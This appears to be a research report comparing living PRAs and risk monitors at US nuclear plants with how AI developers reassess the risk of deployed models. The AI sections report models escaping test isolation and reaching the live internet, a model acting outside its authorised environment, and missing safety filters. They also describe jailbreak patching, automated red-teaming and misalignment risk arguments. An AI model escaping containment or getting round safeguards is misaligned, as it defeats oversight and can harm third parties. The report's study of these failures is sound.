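Some commissioners who voted for the plan still objected to parts of it. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, objected to judging engineering inspections by the seriousness of what they find. They are meant to catch hidden faults before equipment fails, so many minor findings can mean that they are working. He wanted to keep them annual and warned that the changes as a whole would make the NRC rely more on owners to find their own mistakes. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, also wanted an annual inspection. He recalled that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had faulted the NRC for focusing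 on new licences at the expense of operating plants. He also disputed the staff's impression that inspection effort had stayed about level since 2000, noting that it had peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a site between 2007 and 2012.

King acknowledges part of this in his list of drawbacks. Without large team inspections, the staff wrote, "some latent issues may be missed", and signs of declining performance could take longer to find. Before the vote, an NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT, that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant for safety.

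The good operating record is a weaker argument for reducing PRA checks than for reducing other inspections, because an outdated model doesn't shut a reactor down or trip an alarm. The eight plants the working group visited belonged to the same well-performing fleet, and their models still omitted failure modes and used old data. But the cuts did not abolish the PRA check, and a resident inspector who follows one modification from the workshop to the model of record may learn more than a large team that reads procedures.

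Those inspectors need senior reactor analysts to help them choose good samples and run the SPAR models, but the NRC is losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports above-normal attrition and a White House budget proposal for 2027 that would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency was losing its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

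The NRC plans to finish its own review of the new inspection programme in December 2028. That may be too early to show how well the PRA check works, because a plant that approved a new model of record in the summer of 2026 may not have to replace it until 2029 or 2030.

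## Have living PRAs and risk monitors made plants safer?

US reactors run more reliably and have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than when risk monitors first appeared. The monitors probably contributed, but most of the improvement came before the NRC required risk assessments, and several other changes happened in the same years. The published evidence doesn't show how much the monitors or each of the other changes contributed.

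Core damage accidents are too rare for a count of them to show whether living PRAs and risk monitors have made plants safer. Suppose 100 reactors each have a CDF of 100 per million reactor-years. They would average one accident a century and have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without any. If the CDF were 20 per million, the chance would be 94 per cent. An accident-free 30 years is likely in both cases, so researchers have to use indirect measures such as unplanned shutdowns and near misses.

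### The industry's case

According to Weglian, the Maintenance Rule and online maintenance together had "a profound effect" on the US industry. Owners paid attention to their worst systems, equipment performance improved, and unplanned outages became less common. Refuelling outages became shorter because crews did more of the work while the reactor was running, so plants sold more electricity.

EPRI was already making this argument in June 2001, seven months after paragraph (a)(4) took effect, in *Safety Benefits of Risk Assessment at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Gaertner and True 2001). *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (Gaertner, Canavan and True 2008) gave a fuller version. They argue that planners who can see the risk of each configuration keep equipment out of service for shorter periods, especially in the riskier configurations. Outages also become simpler,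 and therefore safer, when there is less work to fit into them.

U.S. nuclear plants perform much better than they did in 1980. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that the median plant was able to produce 62.7 per cent of its possible output in 1980 and 91.1 per cent in 2000. The average capacity factor, a plant's actual output as a share of the maximum, reached a record 93.4 per cent in 2018. The average refueling outage is about a third as long as it was in the 1990s.

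The 60 per cent fall in accident precursors that King reported shows that near misses have also become less common. The NRC identified seven precursors in 2020, four of which had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to core damage. The number of event reports that needed a closer look as potential precursors was at a historic low.

### When the improvement came

NEI's yearly count of unplanned reactor trips, or sudden shutdowns, makes it possible to compare the improvement with the dates of the rules.

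| Year | Unplanned trips at all US reactors | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 | NRC asks owners to search their plants for weaknesses |
| 1991 | 201 | NRC issues the Maintenance Rule |
| 1996 | 138 | Rule takes effect in July |
| 1997 | 90 | First full year under the rule |
| 2000 | 92 | Risk assessments become compulsory in November |
| 2010 | 77 | |
| 2018 | 44 | |

About 60 per cent of the fall in the count between 1988 and 2018 had happened by 1996, and 80 per cent by 2000. In the first decade that plants had to assess risk before maintenance, the count fell only from 92 to 77. That requirement therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

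Risk monitors themselves could explain more of the fall in trips, because plants adopted them before they had to. *Risk-Informed Applications and Online Maintenance in France and the United States* (Verdier, 2012) reports that by 1996 most US plants were using such tools or planning to. The largest one-year drop in trips came in 1997, just after the Maintenance Rule took effect. The drop was too large to be chance alone, although a count of trips also falls when more reactors are idle. But trips had been falling steadily since 1988, when monitors were still new.

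### What else changed

Owners had several other reasons to run their plants better. In the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Owners who sold power at market prices lost money whenever a reactor stopped, so they had more reason to prevent breakdowns. Companies also merged, which put more reactors under operators who specialised in running them.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the heads of the nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to push every plant towards higher standards. NEI attributes part of the fall in trips to INPO's work on single faults that can shut a reactor down. It also credits a strong regulator and a better safety culture.

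Longer fuel cycles also raised the capacity factor. Verdier reports that most US plants went from refuelling every 12 months to every 18 or 24. A plant that shuts for 60 days every 12 months can run at most 84 per cent of the time. Refuelling every 18 months instead raises the maximum to 89 per cent, and halving the outage as well raises it to about 94.5 per cent. In this example, half the gain comes from the longer fuel cycle, not from moving maintenance out of the outage.

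The rest of the Maintenance Rule took effect four years before paragraph (a)(4) did. In the Union of Concerned Scientists blog post *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, Lochbaum (2016), a frequent critic of the industry, calls the rule "the best thing the NRC has done" in his nearly 40 years in the field.

Lochbaum admires the requirement to keep checking whether maintenance works. Owners must look for patterns in their failures, so that they can tell a few unrelated breakdowns from a wider problem. He doesn't discuss the risk assessments that plants make before each job. Weglian's account also starts with owners concentrating on their worst systems. The monitoring requirement is meant to make them do this, and they don't need a risk monitor for it.

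### Why the calculated risk fell

EPRI also relies on the fall in calculated CDF. Gaertner and colleagues report that the average for US plants fell from just under 100 per million reactor-years in 1992 to 32 in 2000 and 20 in 2005. A chart in slides from NEI (2024) labels the change since 1992 "Factor of 20". Ferrante's 2026 presentation for EPRI, *History of RIDM in the United States, Challenges and Solutions*, plots CDF against the rising capacity factor and describes good risk-informed decisions as "intrinsically connected" to safety improvements.

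A plant's CDF can fall because the plant is safer or because its analysts have improved the model. Suppose cautious analysts at the two-diesel plant had put the other accident sequences at 40 per million and later corrected the figure to 10. The CDF would fall from 50.5 to 20.5 per million with no change to the plant. This matters for the comparison with 1992 because some of the PRAs from that time were relatively simple, as Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge. They also name model improvements as one cause of the decline.

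To remove this effect, EPRI's team took one of the NRC's older PRA models and replaced only its data. The CDF fell about fourfold, so they concluded that better performance explained much of the decline. NEI similarly found that newer data reduced the risk in the NRC's models of a range of representative plants by a factor of 3 to 7.

These tests are much better evidence than the overall trend, but new data don't always reflect a better plant. In EPRI's test, the risk from a large break in the reactor's cooling pipes fell by a factor of 14. No US power reactor has ever had such a break, so fewer breaks can't explain the drop. Part of it may come from more reliable emergency equipment, and the rest from a longer record without a break.

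When a record contains no failures, analysts often estimate the failure rate as if there had been half a failure. With no pipe breaks in 1,000 reactor-years, the estimate is 500 breaks per million reactor-years. With none in 4,000 reactor-years, it falls to 125, even if the pipes are no stronger than before.

Other results in the test cover events common enough to count. The risk from losing the outside grid halved. The risk from reactor trips in which the plant's normal cooling kept working fell by a factor of 16, which fits the large fall in trips. But a lower failure rate has the same effect on the CDF whether it comes from a risk monitor, a new owner or a better pump, so the test can't separate these causes.

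### Comparing plants with each other

Kadak and Matsuo (2007), in *The nuclear industry's transition to risk-informed regulation and operation*, came closer to testing the causal claim. They concluded that utilities using risk information in their operations showed "dramatic improvement in safety" on INPO's indicators, and that using this information did not make safety worse.

Verdier presents a comparison of 35 "risk active" plants, which had adopted rigorous risk management, with 19 "risk inactive" plants, which had only applied risk-informed regulations such as the Maintenance Rule. INPO scores plants from 0 to 100 on a mixture of measures, including output, unplanned shutdowns, the state of safety systems and workers' radiation doses. Between 1995 and 2004, the average score of the active plants rose about 40 per cent faster than that of the inactive plants. From 2000 to 2004, the active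 plants averaged 91.8 and the inactive plants 89.7.

But the active plants started with lower scores, so they had more room to improve on a scale that stops at 100. Their owners also chose to be active, and a new management team might have brought in risk tools and repaired neglected equipment at the same time. The score would then have risen even if only the repairs had mattered. Both groups also had to assess maintenance risk under the Maintenance Rule, so the comparison doesn't show how plants would have done without those assessments.

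Verdier found no clear difference between the groups in accident precursors. His measure is the sum of the chances of core damage from all the precursors in a year, divided by the number of plants. For the active plants, it stayed below 10 in a million every year from 1994 to 2003 except 1996, when Catawba 2 lost outside power while a diesel generator was unavailable. The inactive plants had very few significant precursors from 1997 to 2000 but did worse than the active ones from 2001 to 2003.

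A single event can determine the result of such a comparison. If one of 19 plants has an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, like the one at Vogtle, it adds 53 in a million to the group's average for that year. Verdier concludes that the active plants at least did no worse. This is reasonable, but with so few events, a moderate difference in either direction could easily go undetected.

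A stronger study would use the dates on which plants adopted a tool. RICT programmes would suit this, because the NRC has approved them for different reactors at different times since 2007. Researchers could compare each plant before and after approval with similar plants that were still waiting, accounting for changes of owner and whether the plant sold power at market prices. They would also need a measure that a risk monitor should affect directly, such as the hours per year when two backups for the same safety function are out of service together. The comparison in Verdier's thesis uses fixed groups and broad scores, so it can't show whether performance changed when a plant began using a monitor.

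### The French alternative

France has run a large fleet of reactors under a different system. When Verdier wrote his thesis, as part of research sponsored by the French operator EDF, French plants were not required to assess risk before maintenance. Instead, fixed rules in their technical specifications limited combinations of failures.

The rules put the loss of important safety equipment in group 1. Operators generally could not take such equipment out of service by choice while the reactor was running, unless the regulator had approved a limited allowance for it. If two group 1 losses occurred at once, the crew had between 1 and 24 hours to begin shutting down, depending on the equipment. With three or more, they had one hour. Less serious losses were in group 2. At full power, the crew had to begin shutting down within 24 hours if five of these occurred at once.

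In the earlier RICT example, a pump fails on the fourth day of a diesel repair, and the two-diesel plant then has almost four more days before it must begin shutting down. If both losses belonged to group 1, a French crew would have at most 24 hours. The French rules are easier to apply, and an error in a PRA can't lengthen the time allowed. But the rules treat a harmless combination as strictly as a dangerous one. Verdier thought they were cautious enough for most configurations, though a risk calculation might reveal exceptions.

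The two systems led to different maintenance practices. US plants did more than 70 per cent of their maintenance with the reactor running, and maintained nearly half of their safety-significant equipment this way. French plants rarely maintained safety-significant equipment with the reactor running. EDF tried to use PRA to relax the limits on diesel generators, but failed because of difficulties inside the company and with the regulator.

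For some equipment, the maintenance that French and US plants do at power differs less than their rules do. Operators of EDF's 900-megawatt reactors could not take a low-pressure emergency cooling pump out of service for preventive maintenance at power, while a typical US plant could take out a whole train of emergency cooling for three days. But US crews used this freedom for jobs lasting a couple of hours and left major overhauls for refuelling outages.

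Verdier compares the countries' rules and practices but not their reactors' safety, so his work doesn't show which system is better. In 2019 the head of INPO told the US Senate that the American industry was the highest-performing in the world by the standards of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. That ranking includes output as well as safety. A comparison with France would also have to account for EDF's standardised designs, its position as the only operator, and its practice of varying reactor output to follow demand.

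### Inspection findings since 2000

The NRC's inspection results have also improved. NEI reports that about three quarters of US plants had only green (the mildest rating) indicators and findings in 2000, and that all of them did by the end of 2019. These totals combine all kinds of findings, so they don't show how often plants assessed maintenance risk badly.

They are also weak evidence that the assessments were good. When the current inspection system began, an NRC task group found that the grading method could wrongly rate risky maintenance configurations as green. The worksheets for each site were also not detailed enough to assess several items being out of service at once. To correct this, the NRC developed the separate method it now uses for maintenance findings.

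Even under the newer method, a plant can fail to assess the risk at all and still receive only a green finding. If nobody at the two-diesel plant assessed a 60-hour overhaul of diesel A, the unassessed ICDP would be just under 1 in a million, and the finding would be green. A plant could do this several times a year without receiving a more serious grade, as long as the NRC treated each case separately.

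The NRC's description of the method lists errors for inspectors to look for. Some are the kinds found earlier at Perry and Surry, where staff did not reassess the risk after a breakdown or used a tool beyond its limits. Others include leaving equipment, flooding or outside hazards out of the assessment, ignoring work that has often caused a reactor to trip, and skipping precautions that the plant's procedures require.

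According to the NRC, a wrong assessment may not by itself add much to a plant's overall risk. But staff who don't know the plant is in a risky configuration may leave it that way longer than necessary, skip precautions, or start another job that makes it worse. A monitor's effect therefore depends on what people do after reading it, which neither the CDF nor a count of green findings measures.

### Does the calculation encourage more work at power?

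If a plant can show that taking equipment out of service adds little risk, its owner has a reason to do it more often or for longer. Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases equipment has spent more time out of service, but they reply that plants now have controls that the old specifications lacked, such as limits on other work, checks of the weather and the grid, and briefings on what to do if outside power fails.

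The extra work also has to improve the equipment enough to make up for the time it is out of service. Suppose the two-diesel plant used to overhaul its diesels only during refuelling outages, and now takes each one out for 2 per cent of the year while the reactor is running. The average CDF rises from 20.5 to 26.2 per million reactor-years. To bring it back to 20.5, the maintenance would have to cut each diesel's chance of failing from 5 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. That is possible, but as Lochbaum points out, routine maintenance can also break equipment that was working.

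A request for more repair time can lead an owner to add equipment. Many plants have extended the limit for a diesel repair from three days to 14, and Verdier notes that major work at power sometimes requires changes to the plant. If the two-diesel plant lengthened its yearly overhaul of each diesel from three days to 14, its average CDF would rise from about 23 to 31 per million. If the owner also installed a third generator that supplied power in four out of five cases when the diesels couldn't, the average would fall to about 14. The plant would be even safer with the new generator and the shorter overhauls, but the owner would then have less reason to buy the generator.

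The industry's strongest reply is that maintenance at power makes the refuelling outage less risky. If Vogtle had overhauled the diesel earlier, with the reactor running, both diesels would have been available when the truck cut the plant's outside power. Verdier adds that crews are less distracted outside an outage and that plants can rely more on their own staff. But the reactor may have to shut down if the job overruns, so planners usually schedule it to take no more than half the permitted time.

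Few owners in EPRI's 2014 survey could calculate whether this trade reduced total risk. A plant without a quantified shutdown model can calculate the risk added at power but not the risk removed from the outage.

Extending repair times also avoids some forced shutdowns, but such cases may be rare. Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, searched the NRC's event reports for shutdowns that technical specifications had required since 2006. They found only two that a RICT programme could have prevented. The others involved leaks, which such programmes don't cover. Their count may understate the benefit, because a plant that gets emergency permission to keep running has no shutdown to report.

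South Texas had received such permission before it had a RICT programme. One of the second reactor's diesel generators failed so badly that manufacturers had to make some replacement parts from scratch. The NRC granted a 99-day extension based on the plant's PRA. The plant postponed other maintenance, increased supervision and brought in temporary generators, which it did not count in its calculation. It kept its average yearly CDF below the limit it had set before the extension. EPRI argues that without the PRA, the regulator would have had no basis for judging how safe the extension was.

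Three Mile Island used a similar argument in early 2006. Staff discovered they had missed a required test of some vent valves during the previous outage, and they could do the test only with the reactor shut down. A risk assessment showed that waiting until the next outage would add very little risk, so the plant avoided a three-day shutdown.

Both decisions may have been right, since a forced shutdown carries its own risk. But both calculations supported the choice that saved the owner money, so the regulator needs to check such calculations carefully. Today's RICT programmes, with their 30-day backstop, are stricter than the South Texas decision.

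Another NRC measure, the Mitigating System Performance Index, discourages excessive maintenance at power. It tracks how often important safety equipment is unavailable over three years, counting planned work as well as breakdowns. An owner who takes a diesel generator out of service too often risks losing the plant's green rating. According to Verdier, the NRC also advises plants not to abuse their freedom by repeatedly entering and leaving the same configuration.

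### What a monitor could not see at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. *Risk integration methods for high risk industries* (Duvvuru Mohan, Vardon and colleagues, 2019) lists it among its cases of hidden weaknesses, alongside the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents and the Bhopal chemical disaster.

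A risk monitor would not have warned the operators. Nobody had taken the lid out of service, so there was no equipment outage to enter. The staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier refuelling outages, but a monitor has no input for a deposit whose significance nobody has recognised. A standard PRA also assigns a very low frequency to the failure of a sound reactor vessel.

Suppose the same thing happened at the two-diesel plant, and the corroded lid had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting each year. If the emergency cooling failed in one burst out of ten, the corrosion would add 100 per million reactor-years to the CDF. The true CDF with both diesels available would be 120.5 per million, but the monitor would still display 20.5.

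Better records of equipment outages would not have changed that display. For it to change, someone would first have had to inspect the lid closely enough to find the corrosion. Analysts would then have had to add a new failure to the PRA and estimate how likely the thin lining was to burst, with almost no operating experience to guide them.

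## How is the risk of deployed AI systems reassessed today?

AI developers reassess the risk of a deployed system mostly by writing a new report, either every few months or when they have a much stronger model. They monitor use and repair their safeguards more often, but the published assessment doesn't change until the next report. Rules in Europe and the US add further deadlines. Researchers have proposed ways to update an assessment more continuously, but have mostly demonstrated them on templates and hypothetical systems.

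### A report every three to six months

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reassesses risk on a schedule set in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and practices as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, as well as any model in internal use that Anthropic has found to pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports, either of acting against its developers' intentions or of automating AI research.

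Anthropic must analyse risks between reports if it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed in public, and it then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Both triggers concern stronger models. If a safeguard fails on a model that is already in use, the policy lets Anthropic report the failure later, generally in the next Risk Report. A failure the day after a coverage date could therefore stay out of the reports for about seven months, because the report published 30 days later would not cover it and the next would come six months after that.

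The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July, so it did not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released before the report came out. The blogger thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a shorter cycle, with evaluations every three months, and the company missed one deadline by three days. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations. According to the policy's changelog, the short cycle had also left teams less time to improve their methods.

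The 30-day deadline for internal models starts when Anthropic reaches its finding, not when staff begin using the model, so it depends on somebody noticing the change. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its stock market listing that it had not always recognised faster model development immediately and might fail to recognise it in time in the future.

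### A verdict in words

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning towards a harmful goal without leaving a visible trace. Later claims cover misalignment that Anthropic knows about, misalignment it may have missed, and how likely its safeguards are to prevent catastrophic harm in each case.

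As thezvi explains, Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that shows up in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each part is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does, multiplied by the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of the three.

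This resembles how a PRA adds up accident sequences, but Anthropic fills in the factors with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". On its web page, Anthropic says Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", yet a reader can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If a safeguard got worse, these phrases wouldn't show how much the total had risen. The blogger accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would calculate it.

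The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities, much as contaminated fuel can disable both diesel generators at a nuclear plant. It concluded that the claims supported a rating of "very low" risk, but chose "low" because it was uncertain.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the tests. The August report covers an internal model called Model 2. On a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic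 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The thresholds for judging the results have changed too. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research twice and its definition of novel chemical and biological weapons production once. Under the July revision, the research threshold has not been crossed if AI tools speed up the work but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic logs the changes publicly and may have good reasons for each, but they make it harder to compare one report with the next. UA.News reports that the company is considering further changes to the policy and expects that it may soon reach the threshold.

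### Who checks the report

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then approve it. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve it.

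An outside review is required if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. It is otherwise required only if the Trust asks for one, which the Trust did not do for the August report. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, but this does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

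METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. In its review, dated 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An inadequate argument doesn't mean that the risk was high, and a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. The review came more than two months after the report, so if the next report had followed at the shortest interval the policy allows, Anthropic would have had only a few weeks to act on the criticism.

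### Safeguards that change faster than the assessment

Most of the day-to-day updating happens in the safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 plans described classifiers, filters that check requests and answers as they pass, and monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards. When the monitoring or an outside tester finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, staff are meant to patch it quickly and retrain the classifiers on the new pattern.

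Anthropic also tests the classifiers continually. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the system's results with those of programmes that paid outsiders to find them between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The system lets Anthropic retest its biological weapons classifiers without waiting for outsiders. Anthropic's goal was to at least match the outsiders, and it counted this as complete on 6 October. The goal was part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a public list of aims that are not hard commitments.

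A classifier's test results don't apply to conversations in which it isn't switched on. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been missing from 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors over eleven months. Anthropic also replaced its February verdict with a less favourable one.

This fault became public because the policy requires each report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. But an assessment that assumes a filter is working can stay wrong until someone checks. Likewise, a risk monitor will still show a pump in service if the shift crew never entered its removal.

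### Test environments that were not isolated

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents in which it had set up its own tests incorrectly. The tests should have kept the models off the live internet, but according to thezvi, one evaluation gave them unintended access 141,006 times, and three of those cases affected real websites. Anthropic found the problem only when it reviewed its records after an incident at OpenAI.

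The test environment lacked the isolation its designers intended, and routine monitoring did not alert anyone to the open connection. The monitoring failure matters more for reassessment, because Anthropic's August argument relies partly on the company's ability to notice trouble in its logs. The blogger cites these tests as a reason to doubt that ability.

Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a critic's list quoted by thezvi, and later walked the statement back. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) had asked the company about the incidents on 10 August. On 2 September he wrote that its answers were insufficient and that it had not released the logs. He said Anthropic had also not addressed his question about how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment. The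 answer would help outsiders judge whether the incidents were isolated.

### Reviews at each stage at OpenAI

OpenAI ties its safety reviews to stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages. The company first trains and tests a model in isolated environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally offers it to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access, and the company's Safety Advisory Group may examine their decision.

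OpenAI's protections change from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once people use the model for ordinary work, it needs wider access, and its own behaviour and the product's built-in controls matter more. A test result from training therefore can't establish whether the model is safe in ordinary use.

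OpenAI introduced some of these controls after isolation failed to contain its models in July. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and has its strongest models repeatedly test the barriers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI cites aviation and nuclear power as the standard to aim for, but expects their rigour to be hard to match because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected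 complexity.

The proposal followed another failure, in which a flaw in OpenAI's network settings gave a model in training limited internet access on 20 September. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a "control room" that can halt further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI can act before it finishes a new risk assessment, just as a nuclear crew can reset a tripped switch before recalculating the risk.

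### What the rules require

In Europe, the main detailed rules on updates are in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. For models that pose what the law calls systemic risk, a company gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which includes its justification for accepting the risk.

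The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, and changes in how people use the model. Evidence that the original tests were unreliable also counts, as do serious incidents and near misses, even those involving a similar model from another company.

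These triggers are wider than Anthropic's. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a new tool for running programs on a customer's computer. The underlying model is no more capable, so Anthropic's policy would not require a new analysis between reports. Under the European code, if the change were material, the company would have to finish a full risk assessment and update its report before offering the tool. But the company is the first to judge whether a change is material.

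California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers safety incidents.

| | Regular updates | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models; check of its safety framework at least every 12 months | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
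| California | Review of the framework at least once a year; summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | | Report within 72 hours |

Under the EU's six-month rule, a company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access have not changed since the last one, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. If it does update a Model Report, it must get the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

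In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law does not require an independent audit, so the state mostly depends on what developers tell it.

### Arguments that flag their own weak points

None of these deadlines comes with a method for revising an assessment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed open research questions, including when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment.

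In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a method of reassessing risk that they took from self-driving cars, not nuclear plants. Developers write the safety case in a form that software can check, and attach measurable indicators to its claims. If an indicator crosses its limit, the software flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. People then decide how to repair the argument.

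For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a complicated cyberattack, and support this by claiming that it solves fewer than 10 per cent of a set of difficult hacking exercises. If a new tool raises the result to 18 per cent, the system marks both the claim and the conclusion that the model is safe as unsupported. The developer then has to find other evidence, add safeguards or restrict access. The system rechecks a claim only when new results arrive, so it would miss this change if nobody repeated the exercises.

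The system is only semi-automated, and it can't detect a danger missing from the original argument. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for a cyber safety case, not on a deployed model.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the closest counterparts to a risk monitor, an estimate of misuse risk intended to be updated continuously during deployment. In the paper, a hypothetical developer pays testers to break through its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It puts the result into a model of how many people would attempt serious misuse and how far the extra effort would deter them. If testers who once needed a month to find a jailbreak start finding one in a day, the estimated risk rises at once, and the developer can respond before it crosses a limit set in advance.

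### PRA applied to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) draws directly on PRA methods from nuclear power and aerospace. A nuclear PRA starts from a list of initiating events, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system. Assessors instead go through aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, tools and access, and ask what harm each could contribute to.

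They then trace pathways from those aspects to harm in society. They work forwards from what the system can do and backwards from outcomes to avoid, because each direction can reveal steps missed in the other. For each pathway, they estimate a likelihood band and a severity band, and record the evidence and assumptions behind both. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

Written assumptions make an assessment easier to update, which is also why the IAEA wanted every part of a living PRA to be traceable. If a company gives its model access to the internet, assessors can find the pathways that were assessed on the assumption that it had none. But the workbook doesn't receive live data, so someone has to notice the change and revise the affected estimates, usually without the failure records that nuclear analysts have for pumps and diesels. The framework provides a method for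 assessments that support decisions throughout a system's life, but it doesn't document an assessment that a developer has kept current.

### Estimating misuse from test scores

Barrett, Murray and colleagues assessed a narrower risk more quantitatively in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine models of cyberattacks, divided each attack into steps, and estimated for each model how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. They cite nuclear power as an industry that moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment for similar reasons.

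Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is $40 million a year. If an AI model lets each group attempt eight attacks and raises the success rate to 6 per cent, the expected loss rises to $96 million a year, so the model contributes $56 million.

Estimating the change from 4 to 6 per cent is the hard part. Barrett and colleagues showed human experts how well AI models performed on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked them what such scores would mean for real attackers. They also used language models to simulate experts. To see how uncertainty in the estimates affected the result, they used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from the range of estimates. They found that AI increased attackers' effectiveness, speed and reach, though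 in ways that varied by attack.

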